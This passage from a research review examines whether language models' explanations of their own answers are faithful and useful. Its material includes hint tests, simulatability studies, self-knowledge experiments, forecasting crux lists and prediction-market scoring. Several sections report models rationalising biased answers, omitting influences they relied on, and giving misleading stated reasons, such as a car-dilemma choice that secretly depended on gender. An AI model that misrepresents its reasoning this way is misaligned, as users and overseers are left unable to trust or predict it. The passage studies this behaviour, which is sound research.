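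Mentioning a factor doesn't show that a model's decision depends on it. In *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 acknowledged an increased probability in 92–97% of its stated reasons but changed its decision in only 30% of cases. Some other factors substantially changed models' decisions without appearing in their reasons.

### Flips caused by wording, and flips that aren't errors

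*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing faithfulness tests don't suit models' explanations of themselves, partly because models are so sensitive to wording. Adding "Please answer this question" to a prompt can make answers less accurate. If a model rewrites a film review and its answer flips, an incidental change of wording might be the cause. This is a serious problem for tests on free text, but less so for Mayne and colleagues, who changed only the values in a fixed template and found that predictions were stable across 50 wordings. An explanation can also be useful without giving an exact threshold, for example by helping an observer predict the model's answers to similar questions, which is how *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) defines faithfulness.

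A change in prediction is also different from an error, and Mayne and colleagues never compared the models' predictions with real incomes, house prices or diagnoses. A model that can't say at what blood pressure its prediction would change might still know which blood pressures are dangerous, since textbooks discuss those at length but contain nothing about where a particular model changes its prediction. The doctor could therefore get a good answer to "when would this prediction be wrong?" even if the model answers "what would change your prediction?" poorly.

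## Do a model's explanations help others predict what it will do?

Early tests of whether models explain their answers faithfully used planted hints. A researcher adds a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that a professor favours option B, then checks whether the model switches to B and whether its explanation mentions the professor. Turpin and colleagues ran such tests in 2023, and Chen and colleagues in 2025. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the models in the 2023 study generally rationalised their biased answers, and those in the 2025 study acknowledged the hints they had used in only a minority of their written reasoning. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), Hao, Chen and colleagues inserted text into three models' reasoning that gave a reason for leaving out an obvious item, such as Einstein from a list of great scientists.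 The models later mentioned absurd reasons 1–18% of the time and plausible ones 14–71%.

Hint tests can catch an explanation that leaves out a known influence, but passing one shows little, because a model that mentions the professor and omits everything else that mattered would still pass. The tests also need hints that change the model's answer, and hints change frontier models' answers less and less often. Someone reading ordinary advice, with no planted professor, wants to know whether the explanation helps them predict what the model would say in a slightly different case.

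### Measuring how much an explanation helps

*Simulatability* is how well an observer can predict a model's answers to related questions after reading its explanation. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that answers that dolphins swim, with the explanation that all aquatic animals do. A reader would expect it to answer that starfish swim too. If it answers that they don't, both answers are right, but the explanation misled the reader about how the model reaches its answers.

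Observers get some predictions right without any explanation, because similar questions often have the same answer. To find out what the explanation adds, researchers have the observer predict both without it and with it:

simulatability gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

An observer who starts at 80% can gain at most 20 percentage points, while one who starts at 50% can gain 50. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, a study from February 2026, therefore divides the gain by the largest gain possible:

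normalized simulatability gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises an observer's accuracy from 80% to 85%, the normalized gain is 0.05 ÷ 0.20 = 0.25. In 100 predictions, the observer makes 15 mistakes instead of 20, a quarter fewer. A rise from 50% to 55% gives only 0.10. The measure is 1 if the explanation makes every prediction correct, 0 if it doesn't help, and negative if it causes more mistakes than it prevents. It counts only the net effect, so an explanation that corrects eight predictions and makes three others wrong scores the same as one that corrects five and makes none wrong.

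### A test of eighteen models

The researchers took descriptions of people from six datasets and attached a yes-or-no question to each, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee will soon leave. A seventh set contained moral dilemmas about self-driving cars. They paired each question with a similar one, producing 7,000 pairs. In the six datasets, the two descriptions in a pair differed in at most two features. Eighteen models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, answered the questions and explained their answers. Five predictor models then predicted each model's answer to the second question in a pair from its answer to the first, both with and without its explanation.

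All 18 models' explanations helped predictors. The normalized gain ranged from 11.0% for Qwen 3 0.6B, the smallest model, to 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B. GPT-5.2's explanations raised the predictors' accuracy from 72.5% to 82.1%, a normalized gain of 34.7%. The smallest models gave the least useful explanations, but above a modest size, larger models' explanations were not clearly more useful.

The gain also depends on who is predicting. These figures average over all 18 models, and the last column follows from the other two:

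| Predictor | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalized gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0% | 76.9% | 34% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 66.9% | 77.8% | 33% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.2% | 79.5% | 36% |
| GPT-5 mini | 77.9% | 83.2% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.4% | 84.2% | 23% |

The two best predictors gained least, even after normalizing, so a still better one might gain less again.

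Explanations also reduced all five predictors' bias toward expecting answers to change. When a model's answer stayed the same, the predictors wrongly expected it to change 17–39% of the time without the explanation and 12–20% of the time with it. Some of the gain in prediction may therefore come from explanations making the model seem more likely to keep its first answer, which almost any sensible explanation could do.

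The normalized gain also varied by subject, averaging 42.8% for questions about diabetes but only 6.0% for the moral dilemmas. The Gemma 3 models' explanations of their moral choices made predictions worse, with a normalized gain of −30.4% for the 12B model. Inconsistent answers account for only part of the shortfall. Always predicting Qwen3-32B's most common answer to each question would have given a normalized gain of 77.8%, compared with 35.6% using its explanations.

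### Explanations that mislead every predictor

The researchers call an explanation "highly misleading" if all five predictors guess wrong after reading it. Among the ten models they list, the share of highly misleading explanations ranged from 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash to 15.1% for Qwen 3 0.6B. The definition includes cases where predictors were already wrong before reading the explanation, so the explanations didn't necessarily cause all of these mistakes.

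In one dilemma, a self-driving car will kill four men if it continues straight and four women if it swerves. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it would therefore follow "the principle of not taking active measures". When the genders were swapped, it chose to swerve, which again killed the men. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly.

A faithful stated condition would have been "I would choose differently if the men and women changed places". GPT-5.2's explanation implied that the swap would not change its choice, and a reader who hadn't seen the second dilemma had no reason to doubt it.

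Explanations can also mislead by leaving something out. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 explained its prediction of a person's income without mentioning race or marital status, yet changed the prediction when those details changed. But the models didn't seem to hide the influence of sensitive characteristics in general. On the income questions, misleading explanations were about equally common whether or not the two people being compared differed in race, sex or age. The models explained their use of some ordinary facts less well. When they predicted whether breast cancer would return, their explanations were misleading 1.83 times as often if the two patients differed in whether they had received radiation therapy.

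### People gained less than models did

All the predictors in that study were language models. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, also tested people. They paired each of 50 yes-or-no questions like "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" with seven kinds of follow-up question. Twenty-eight volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers to the follow-ups, first without and then with its explanation of the original answer. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, a normalized gain of about 5%, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

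With about 700 predictions in each round, two percentage points is about 14 extra correct predictions, which could be due to chance. The rise in confidence is much larger and more worrying, because the volunteers felt they understood the model far better but could predict it only slightly better. Some abandoned correct predictions because of a persuasive detail. For example, one volunteer noted that the explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and concluded that the model would call police work dangerous.

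Language models doing a similar task gained much more, about 30 percentage points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one. Hong and Roth also recorded how often these models guessed at all, so part of the gain may come from guessing more often once they had an explanation. When models and people tried to predict the same answers, their predictions matched only about 60% of the time. The gains in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* therefore don't show how much a human reader would benefit.

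The choice of follow-up question affected the volunteers' accuracy more than the explanations did. Without explanations, they were right 82% of the time when the follow-up only changed a word such as "all" to "some", but 36% of the time when it overturned something the original question took for granted. Explanations raised these figures by two and four points, respectively. An explanation can't help much if the model's answer to the follow-up is already easy to predict, or if the follow-up changes something the explanation doesn't mention. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* kept the two questions similar by changing at most two features. In a separate test, the normalized gain shrank as the questions became less alike.

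### Medical suggestions and news summaries

Limpijankit and colleagues studied free-text responses, which are closer to advice than yes-or-no answers are. GPT-4 Turbo summarised news articles and answered patients' questions from a Taiwanese health website, and explained each response. It also wrote new articles and patient questions to which the same explanations should apply. Human annotators then checked how many points from each explanation appeared in the model's response to the new article or question. The share was 81–89% for news summaries and 51–59% for medical suggestions, depending on whether the model explained itself before or after responding. In an automated test of three models, the share was 66–93% for summaries and 46–66% for medical suggestions.

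A patient who expected the same suggestions for similar symptoms would therefore have found nearly half of them missing. The explanation isn't always at fault. Someone with chest pain during exercise should get different advice after mentioning a new high-caffeine supplement, and an explanation written earlier can't account for the supplement.

Neither result can be compared with the gains above, because nobody predicted the responses without an explanation. The prompts asked for very general explanations of summaries, such as that a summary should include the key event. Readers already expect that of any news summary, so such an explanation can be accurate every time without improving anyone's predictions. It has the same weakness as "if market conditions change" in the lease example. The medical explanations named particular symptoms and treatments, which made them more informative but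 easier to contradict.

The medical figures are also less reliable. GPT-4 Turbo correctly split only 57% of the medical explanations into separate points, compared with 96% for news. The researchers scored only the 52 of 90 new patient questions that contained every detail the explanation relied on.

### Is the model's own account the best guide?

A user could instead learn which part of the input the answer depended on. *Feature attribution* finds this out by altering parts of the input and measuring how the answer changes. In a later study, Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, compared feature attribution with models' own explanations. Three small open-weight models answered questions about Wikipedia passages. GPT-5 mini then predicted each model's answer to another question on the same passage, with and without an explanation of the first answer. Hong and Roth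 measured how many more answers it predicted exactly when it had the explanation:

| Explanation of the first answer | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The most influential words | −1.1 to 0.6 |
| The model's explanation, written after answering | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| The most influential sentence | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| The model's step-by-step reasoning, written before answering | 18.4 to 24.0 |

Quoting the most influential sentence helped GPT-5 mini predict a model's answers more than the model's after-the-fact explanation did, the kind users get when they ask "why?". Step-by-step reasoning helped most, but mainly by providing information about the passage. Llama's reasoning improved predictions of its own answers by 24.0 points and predictions of the other two models' answers by 18.2 points on average, so about three-quarters of the benefit wasn't specific to Llama.

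In one of Hong and Roth's examples, the reasoning includes a statement that the passage doesn't mention an Office of Eastern Medicine. The follow-up question is when that office was founded, so someone who has read the reasoning can easily predict that the model won't find an answer.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found the opposite ranking for the Qwen 3 models, whose short explanations helped more than their reasoning did. The reasoning was over five times as long, which may have made the useful parts harder to find. The tasks also differ. Reasoning about a passage can turn up facts that answer other questions about it. A patient's record already lists the facts, so the predictor mainly needs to know how the model weighs them.

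### Does a model know something about itself that outsiders don't?

A model has *privileged access* if it has information about itself that an outside observer with the same evidence lacks. If the model lacks this access, a user could just as well ask a second model to explain the first one's answer.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* tested this by replacing a model's explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer, and measuring whether the replacement helped predictors as much as the original. For example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave. GPT-5.2 emphasised the employee's short time at the company, while Sonnet cited a low salary, an entry-level job, age and education. The two models disagreed about a similar employee who had been there longer and had more education. When predicting one model's answer about this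 second employee, all five predictors were right with that model's own explanation and wrong with the other model's.

Most swaps made much less difference. Depending on the model family, the normalized gain was 30–36% with a model's own explanations and 28–33% with borrowed ones, an advantage of 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. Borrowed explanations therefore provided about nine-tenths of the benefit. The advantage also appeared in models that answered without reasoning first, so it doesn't depend entirely on a model seeing its own reasoning.

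Swapping explanations controls for the answer and for the help that any sensible explanation gives, but not for evidence about the model. The outside model was explaining its own answer and had no information about how the first model assesses other employees. An observer who had watched GPT-5.2 assess hundreds of employees might also have noticed how much weight it gives to time at the company.

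In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model predicts its own behaviour better than another model does when both learn from the same examples. They trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to predict whether a given edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. One version of each model learned from about 24,000 examples of Qwen's behaviour, and another version learned from the same number of examples of Llama's. Neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other did after the same training, so the experiment gave no evidence that either model had privileged access to its own behaviour.

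These results are compatible, because the swaps show that a model's explanation contains something specific to that model, and the training experiment found no evidence that an observer couldn't also learn it from enough examples. But Karvonen and colleagues tested only two small models, and they suggest that with more training data a model might show an advantage over an observer. They also tested predictions about specific edits, not explanations in the model's own words.

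Other experiments have produced conflicting results. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes work by Binder and colleagues, who trained a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations. It was more accurate than a second model trained on the first one's behaviour. But according to Karvonen and colleagues, Binder's team found no such advantage in tests with planted hints. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) did find one in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, using the same two small models as Karvonen's team.

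Li and colleagues also trained several models to describe what features inside Llama-3.1-8B represent, by inserting each feature directly into the model that had to describe it. Llama-3.1-8B scored 76 out of 100 for describing its own features, and Qwen3-8B scored 70. But Llama-3-8B, an earlier version of the target model, scored 77. The advantage may therefore come from having similar internals, which a closely related model has too. (Internal information isn't automatically useful to outsiders. Karvonen and colleagues gave predictor models three tools for reading another model's internal activity, and none of them improved the predictions.)

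Some apparent self-knowledge comes from clues in the question. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, re-examined an experiment in which models predicted how much they would rely on memory over a contradicting statement, such as that the capital of France is Rome. A simple classifier that saw only the two names, "France" and "Rome", did at least as well as the models. Singh and colleagues argue that a test can show that a model has privileged access to its own workings only if the answer can't be predicted from the input alone. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) reports a test of whether models could judge their own temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. They did no better than chance, and no better than when they judged other models' temperatures.

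*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review, concludes that privileged access is possible in some tasks but neither universal nor reliable. The swap results matter more to the design studio's owner than whether the model has privileged access. If they carry over to advice about leases, reasons from a second model that also recommends signing could help the owner predict what the first model would say about another office nearly as well as the first model's own reasons would.

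### Predicting an answer and predicting an error

These studies counted a prediction as correct if it matched the model's answer, even when that answer was wrong. The 10% rent limit in the lease example would help an owner predict the model's recommendations, but not which leases fail.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* shows that a model's explanations can help others predict its answers even when those answers are often wrong. Gemma 3 4B had the highest normalized gain of the 18 models, but on the six datasets with known outcomes, its answers were right only 52.6% of the time on average, barely better than a coin toss.

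The models also rated their confidence in each answer. Explanations raised the predictors' accuracy by 11.9 percentage points when the model's confidence was high and by 4.5 points when it was low. But high-confidence answers were right less often than low-confidence ones (57.3% vs. 67.8%). Low ratings were rare and came disproportionately from a few small models, which may explain some of the difference. Even so, explanations helped predictors more with high-confidence answers, although those answers were no more reliable.

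An explanation can still help someone find a model's errors if that person knows more about the subject than the model does. If GPT-5.2 predicts that an employee will leave and gives their recent hiring as the reason, a manager who knows that new staff at the company usually stay can expect it to be wrong about other new staff too. The manager needs the explanation to learn which rule the model used, and needs knowledge of the company to see that the rule is bad. Someone who asks for advice because they lack that knowledge can't use the explanation this way.

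Researchers could test this directly with the same six datasets. Predictors would guess, with and without the model's explanation, whether its second answer is wrong. The normalized gain would measure how much explanations help to predict errors. The predictors should first answer each question themselves, because a capable predictor could find many errors just by noticing where it disagrees with the model.

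## Can a model name in advance the questions that will decide the matter?

The most useful thing a model could give the studio owner is a short list of questions to settle before signing, such as whether the landlord can end the lease early. Two studies from autumn 2026 tested whether models can write such lists. Reber and colleagues checked whether the questions a model names are the ones on which its own forecasts later disagree. Dai and colleagues checked whether the answers, once known, move prices on a prediction market, where people bet on real events. Neither study measured whether the named questions predict a model's errors, but both come closer to measuring this than tests of hedges or explanations do.

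### Comparing a model's forecasts with one another

Reber and colleagues define a crux as a sub-question on which a model's rollouts disagree and whose answer could have changed the conclusion. A single response therefore can't reveal one. They studied 59 games in the 2026 US college basketball tournament and 15 events from the forecasting site Metaculus, such as whether Frontier Airlines would file for bankruptcy before May 2026. The models made every forecast before the outcome was known.

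For the basketball games, a model first wrote three scouting reports on each team, in the roles of a traditional analyst, a statistician and a specialist in matchups. Three reports on one team and three on the other make nine pairings, and GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, wrote one forecast from each pairing. The comparison then had four steps:

1. Without seeing any forecast, the same model read all six reports and listed uncertain facts on which analysts would disagree and which could change the predicted winner.
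2. It compared the nine finished forecasts in all 36 possible pairs and wrote a yes-or-no question for each fact on which two forecasts took different sides. This gave about 160 questions per game, many of them repeats.
3. The researchers drew 25 questions from each list and mixed them. Another model scored how likely it was that settling one question would also settle another, and a clustering program used these scores to group the 50 questions into about 20 clusters per game.
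4. The researchers counted the clusters that contained questions from both lists. The share of such clusters is the overlap.

The overlap is hard to interpret alone, because a question that resembles no other sits in its own cluster and can never count as shared. Reber and colleagues therefore calculated a permutation baseline. They kept the clusters as they were, removed the labels "predicted" and "discovered", and dealt them out again at random 1,000 times. With 25 labels of each kind, the chance that a cluster of c questions receives both labels is

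1 − 2 × C(25, c) ÷ C(50, c)

where C(n, c) is the number of ways to choose c items from n. This comes to 0 for a single question, 51% for a cluster of two, 77% for three and 95% for five. The baseline is the average over all the clusters.

In the basketball games, the overlap averaged 13.4% against a baseline of 39.2%, and 55 of the 59 games fell below their own baseline. In the Metaculus events, it averaged 39.9% against a baseline of 70.9%, and 13 of the 15 events fell below theirs.

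Questions taken from one finished forecast did better. To make the comparison fair, the researchers removed any discovered question that came from that forecast. This also changed the figures for the predicted lists, whose gap below the baseline on Metaculus fell from 31 to 22 points.

| Source of the questions | Basketball overlap | Basketball baseline | Metaculus overlap | Metaculus baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
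| Predicted in advance | 14.6% | 41.4% | 35.1% | 56.9% |
| One finished forecast | 18.8% | 25.1% | 48.5% | 44.0% |

For each basketball game, the roughly 12 questions from one finished forecast matched 28.6% of the discovered questions, while 25 predicted questions matched 25.7%. On Metaculus, about six questions from one forecast matched 82.9%, and 25 predicted questions matched 80.3%. These matches can be loose, because the Metaculus questions formed only about five clusters per event. A user could therefore ask for a recommendation first and then ask which facts it relied on. But one basketball forecast missed more than 70% of the points on which the other forecasts differed, so finding most of them takes several responses.

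A list written in advance may miss the deciding questions because the model hasn't yet done the reasoning that raises them. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* sampled several continuations from the same partly finished reasoning and found that models' beliefs changed meaningfully as the models deliberated.

### What a score below the baseline means

Reber and colleagues correctly write that the models do "worse than a random shuffle". The shuffle mixes the predicted and discovered questions, so about half of each shuffled list consists of discovered questions. A predicted list can match this baseline only if nobody could tell it apart from the discovered list. A list of irrelevant questions, such as questions about the price of copper, would have an overlap of about zero, so the result does not mean that the predicted questions are worse than random ones.

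Suppose a model's forecasts disagree about five matters, and the model predicted three of them along with two others. Each list has 25 questions, five wordings for each of its five matters. The questions form seven clusters, three of which contain questions from both lists, so the overlap is 43%. The three shared clusters contain ten questions each and the other four contain five each, which gives a baseline of 97%. The model scores 54 points below the baseline even though it predicted three of the five disagreements.

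Any systematic difference between the lists lowers the overlap in this way, including a difference in how specific the questions are. In the basketball games, 91% of the discovered questions contained a specific value, compared with 32% of the predicted ones. For Iowa State against Kentucky, the model predicted the question "Does free-throw performance become a decisive factor?", while one discovered question was whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in a game on March 7. When the researchers asked for specific values, 97% of the predicted questions contained one. The overlap stayed at about 17%, and the gap narrowed from 24.7 to 16.4 points only because the baseline fell, so vagueness can't be the whole explanation.

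The discovered questions are an imperfect standard too. Nobody can say whether free throws were decisive until the game is over, so that question makes a poor stated condition. The turnover question can be answered from the records, but two forecasts may have differed on it just because only one of the scouting reports included the figure.

Some of the disagreements may also be trivial, though they all count equally. In 30 of the 59 games, all nine forecasts picked the same winner, so their disagreements didn't change the pick. The gap was about as large in the 29 games where the forecasts split (16.0% against 40.5%). But if the questions that models fail to predict hardly matter, missing them does the user little harm.

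On Metaculus, the predictor also had less information than the forecasters. GPT-5.4 predicted the cruxes from the question text alone, while the much cheaper GPT-5 nano searched the web before each forecast. The forecasts for Frontier cited a bankruptcy-risk score and the restructuring of a rival, Spirit Airlines, both found through searches. The basketball predictor had all the reports, so missing information can't explain the gap there. One of the eleven prompts used for Metaculus was a premortem, but the researchers pooled its questions with the rest.

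The direction of the result is more certain than its size. Three open-weight models also fell below the baseline in most basketball games, by 7 to 16 points, but a second set of predictions changed the Metaculus gap by about ten points. The matching is uncertain too. The researchers compared the matching model with a language-model judge on 2,000 pairs of questions, but only three of the pairs that the judge called equivalent paired a predicted question with a discovered one, which is the kind of match the overlap depends on. The study did not test how well any leading model from late 2026 predicts its own cruxes.

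Models had almost no advantage in predicting their own disagreements. When Reber and colleagues swapped the forecasting and predicting models, a model anticipated the cruxes of its own forecasts only about one percentage point better than those of another model's. This resembles the explanation swaps, in which explanations borrowed from another model provided most of the benefit.

### Mistakes that every forecast shares

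A false belief that appears in every rollout never becomes a crux, because no two rollouts differ on it. Suppose all 30 forecasts about Frontier rest on the false assumption that the airline has enough cash to last until May. A model that generated the question "Does Frontier have enough cash?" in advance would have identified the exact condition that makes its forecasts wrong, but the question would still count as a miss in the overlap test.

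False beliefs that appear in nearly all of a model's rollouts are also hard to detect. If 95% of rollouts share a false belief, nine independent rollouts will all share it 63% of the time (0.95⁹), and thirty will all share it 21% of the time. More rollouts make such a belief easier to detect, but they don't help if the model always holds it. Errors the model always makes are also the hardest for a user to catch by asking again, since every new answer repeats them.

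Comparing forecasts from different developers' models could reveal some of these beliefs, provided the models don't share them. The extraction step would work on any two forecasts of the same event, but Reber and colleagues compared only forecasts from the same model.

### Scoring a question by how the market reacts

A prediction market provides a standard outside the model. If a contract that pays $1 when an event happens trades at 24 cents, the price implies a 24% chance of the event. Dai and colleagues took 293 resolved questions from Polymarket, a large prediction market, and chose a window of up to 30 days for each. They gave eight models the same news articles, up to ten per question, all from before the window. Each model then wrote one sub-question meant to be settled within the window and to change beliefs about the main question. Another model looked up when and how each sub-question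 was settled, and it agreed with human checkers 92.6% of the time.

The ideal measure of a sub-question is its value of information:

value of information = H(p) − [q × H(p₁) + (1 − q) × H(p₀)]

p is the market's probability before the answer arrives, q is the chance that the answer is yes, and p₁ and p₀ are the market's probabilities after a yes and after a no. H is entropy, so this is the same calculation as the information gain in the lease example, applied to an event instead of wrong advice.

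In practice only one of the two answers ever arrives, and nobody knows q. Dai and colleagues therefore scored the move that actually happened, from p to p′, using average prices over the 24 hours before and after the answer:

score = p′ × log₂(p′ ÷ p) + (1 − p′) × log₂((1 − p′) ÷ (1 − p))

This score, averaged over both possible answers, equals the value of information as long as prices don't drift predictably up or down. The researchers checked their price data and found no such drift.

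One market asked whether any of the jewels stolen from the Louvre in October 2025 would be returned by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6 asked whether French police would identify or arrest a suspect by mid-November. On October 25 the authorities announced two arrests, and the price rose from about 24% to 43%:

0.43 × log₂(0.43 ÷ 0.24) + 0.57 × log₂(0.57 ÷ 0.76) = 0.362 − 0.237 = 0.125 bits

(The published score, from unrounded prices, is 0.135.) Suppose the chance of an arrest had been 50%, and the price would have dropped to 5% without one. That drop would have scored 0.193 bits. The average of the two scores is 0.159, which the first formula also gives. The arrests left the market less certain than before, because 43% is closer to 50% than 24% is, but they were still informative, as the score correctly indicates.

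Dai and colleagues compared the models with two reference points. Picking a random hour in the window scored 0.007 bits on average. Picking the hour with the largest price move, which is possible only in hindsight, scored 0.129 bits. The last two columns of the table, derived from the published rates, show how often the main event happened when the answer to the model's question was yes and when it was no.

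| Model | Average score (bits) | Event happened, answer yes | Event happened, answer no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.016 | 34% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.014 | 37% | 25% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.013 | 33% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.012 | 26% | 28% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.012 | 24% | 29% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.010 | 26% | 29% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.010 | 25% | 30% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.009 | 34% | 28% |

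Only the top three of the eight models' scores were significantly above the random score, and the tests didn't correct for multiple comparisons. Claude Opus 4.6 got about 7% of the way from the random score to the hindsight score. More capable models tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.90 between the score and an index of general ability, so newer models may do better.

Small differences in wording had large effects on a question's score. DeepSeek-V3.1 asked whether a suspect in the Louvre case would be arrested and charged. The charges came four days after the arrests, by which time the market had already reacted, so its question scored 0.002 bits. Both questions concerned police progress towards catching the thieves, and someone following the case might well have found them about equally useful. Models often picked the same topic but set different criteria. When two models wrote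 very similar questions that both included a number, they chose different numbers 84% of the time.

A vague question can also score well by luck. Another market was on whether the K-pop group NewJeans would perform again in 2025. Llama 3.3 70B's question was only whether the members would make a public statement about their plans, and it scored 0.50 bits when news of their return moved the price. Gemini 3.1 Pro's question was whether anyone would announce a new release, fan event or performance, and it scored 0.0007 bits. Dai and colleagues therefore treat only a model's average score as meaningful.

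64.2% of the questions resolved to "no" because nothing had happened by the deadline. The market usually moves little then, so a question about an event that would have been decisive can score almost zero if the event doesn't occur. The earthquake condition in the lease example would have the same problem.

### From price moves to errors

Dai and colleagues also tested whether the questions help other forecasters. Three smaller models forecast each main event, first without a sub-question, then with a sub-question and its eventual answer. With questions from Claude Opus 4.6, their average Brier score improved from 0.198 to 0.176 and their AUROC rose from 0.690 to 0.730. Questions from all eight models improved the Brier score, though GPT-5.4's improved it only modestly and didn't raise the AUROC. Because only the second forecast used information from the future, some of the improvement might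 have come from having any news about the following weeks, including news that nothing had happened.

The answers alone were weakly related to whether the main event happened. Across all eight models, it happened in 30% of cases when the answer was yes and 27% when it was no, a difference that could be due to chance. For each of the top three models, the difference was about ten points or slightly more, but none of these differences was statistically significant on its own. This comparison probably understates how informative the questions were, because a yes sometimes makes the main event less likely, and pooling those questions with the others cancels out part of the relationship. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 asked whether NewJeans would appeal against a court ruling that kept the members under contract, and an appeal would have made a return less likely.

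A move in the market also doesn't mean the model made an error. A forecast of 24% before the Louvre arrests could have been reasonable, even though 43% was more reasonable afterwards. Dai and colleagues had each model forecast the main events as well, so most of the data for a direct test already exist. The model would also need to state, alongside each question, which answer would count against its forecast. Researchers could then check whether the forecasts were worse when that answer came up.

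The redevelopment clause shows how a question can decide a matter without meeting either study's standard. If no rollout mentions the clause, the rollouts won't differ on it. If people could bet on the studio's lease and had all read the contract, the price would already reflect the clause, so it wouldn't move. Yet an owner who finds the clause has good reason to reconsider signing. Forecasts can also disagree about a question that doesn't decide the outcome, as when two basketball forecasts differ on turnovers but both pick the right winner.

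### Asking for the best question or calculating it

A third study suggests that models choose questions better when they work through the possible answers. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) gave models a biological hypothesis, for example that a certain drug makes a gene less active in a certain kind of cancer cell. The models also got a list of 16 related experiments with the results hidden, and had to choose which result to see first.

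Asked directly, no model gained more than 0.062 bits on average from its first choice, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. A random choice gained 0.023. The researchers then calculated the best choice explicitly:

1. One model estimated how likely each experiment was to support the specific claim it tested.
2. A second model made up a plausible supportive result and a plausible unsupportive one.
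3. The first model stated how confident it would be in the main hypothesis after each result.
4. The program picked the experiment that would leave the least uncertainty on average.

This calculation gained 0.155 bits, about two and a half times as much as the best direct answer. It used Ibis0, a model the researchers had trained to state accurate probabilities. When asked directly, Ibis0 did no better than the other models, so accurate probabilities helped only when combined with the calculation.

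The comparison somewhat favours the calculation, because a version of Ibis0 also measured the information gained. The calculation was only slightly ahead of Claude Opus 5 on a more independent measure, how quickly belief in the true answer rose as results came in. Users can still imitate the calculation. The owner, for example, can list several facts and ask for a recommendation under each possible answer, instead of asking which fact matters most. The facts that change the recommendation are worth checking first, if both answers are reasonably likely.

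### Revising an answer on the named evidence

Naming a condition in advance is of little use if the model doesn't change its advice when the condition turns out to be true. A direct test would ask a model how each possible answer to a question would change its advice, reveal the real answer, and compare the actual change with the predicted one. Existing studies cover parts of this test.

*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) compares a model's actual updates with those its own probabilities imply. The researchers measured how probable a model found two rival hypotheses, and how probable it found a piece of evidence under each. Bayes' theorem then gives the update the model should make:

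new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the first is true ÷ chance of the evidence if the second is true)

The study's score is the correlation between these implied updates and the updates the model made, and larger models scored higher. But a correlation doesn't show whether updates are the right size, so a model that always changed its log-odds by twice the right amount would still get a perfect score.

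Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026), in *DERELAB*, tested whether models revise a conclusion when they recognise that new evidence weakens it. The puzzles used made-up words so models couldn't rely on memory. For example, a rule might be that Kitylus are normally Atools, and a later message might reveal an exception. After each new fact, the model stated whether the conclusion held and then whether the fact strengthened it, weakened it or made no difference.

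When a fact overturned a conclusion GPT-5 mini had accepted, the model correctly labelled the fact as weakening the conclusion 95.4% of the time but gave the correct new answer only 20.3% of the time. For Llama 3.1 70B, the figures were 85.1% and 14.9%. GPT-5.1 answered correctly after about 97% of supporting facts but only 3.5% of overturning ones.

These failures depended heavily on the task and the settings. GPT-5 mini had almost no such trouble with puzzles about properties inherited through categories. Extended reasoning reduced Qwen3-32B's gap between supporting and overturning facts from 67 percentage points to less than one. But reasoning doesn't always prevent the failures, since GPT-5 mini also reasons before answering and still had trouble with other tasks.

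The order of the two questions mattered too. When Sadhu and colleagues asked five of the models to judge the fact before answering, four recognised weakening facts much less often, with Gemma 4 31B falling from 97% to 26%. Most models also became worse at revising their answers. A user with a stated condition would naturally follow the same order, asking first whether the new fact matters and then for updated advice. However, the researchers chose the facts, so the results don't show how models respond to conditions they named themselves.

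In the biology study, the models made the opposite mistake and revised too much. Igoe and colleagues measured each update as a change in log-odds and compared it with how often the hypotheses turned out to be supported. Their score is 1 when updates are the right size on average and below 1 when they are too large. Every model scored below 1. Qwen3-30B without reasoning scored 0.13, so its updates were about eight times too large. When it moved from 50% to 80%, it should have moved to about 54%. The frontier models overreacted less. An owner who reports one piece of bad news about a landlord could therefore see the model's advice change more than the news warrants.

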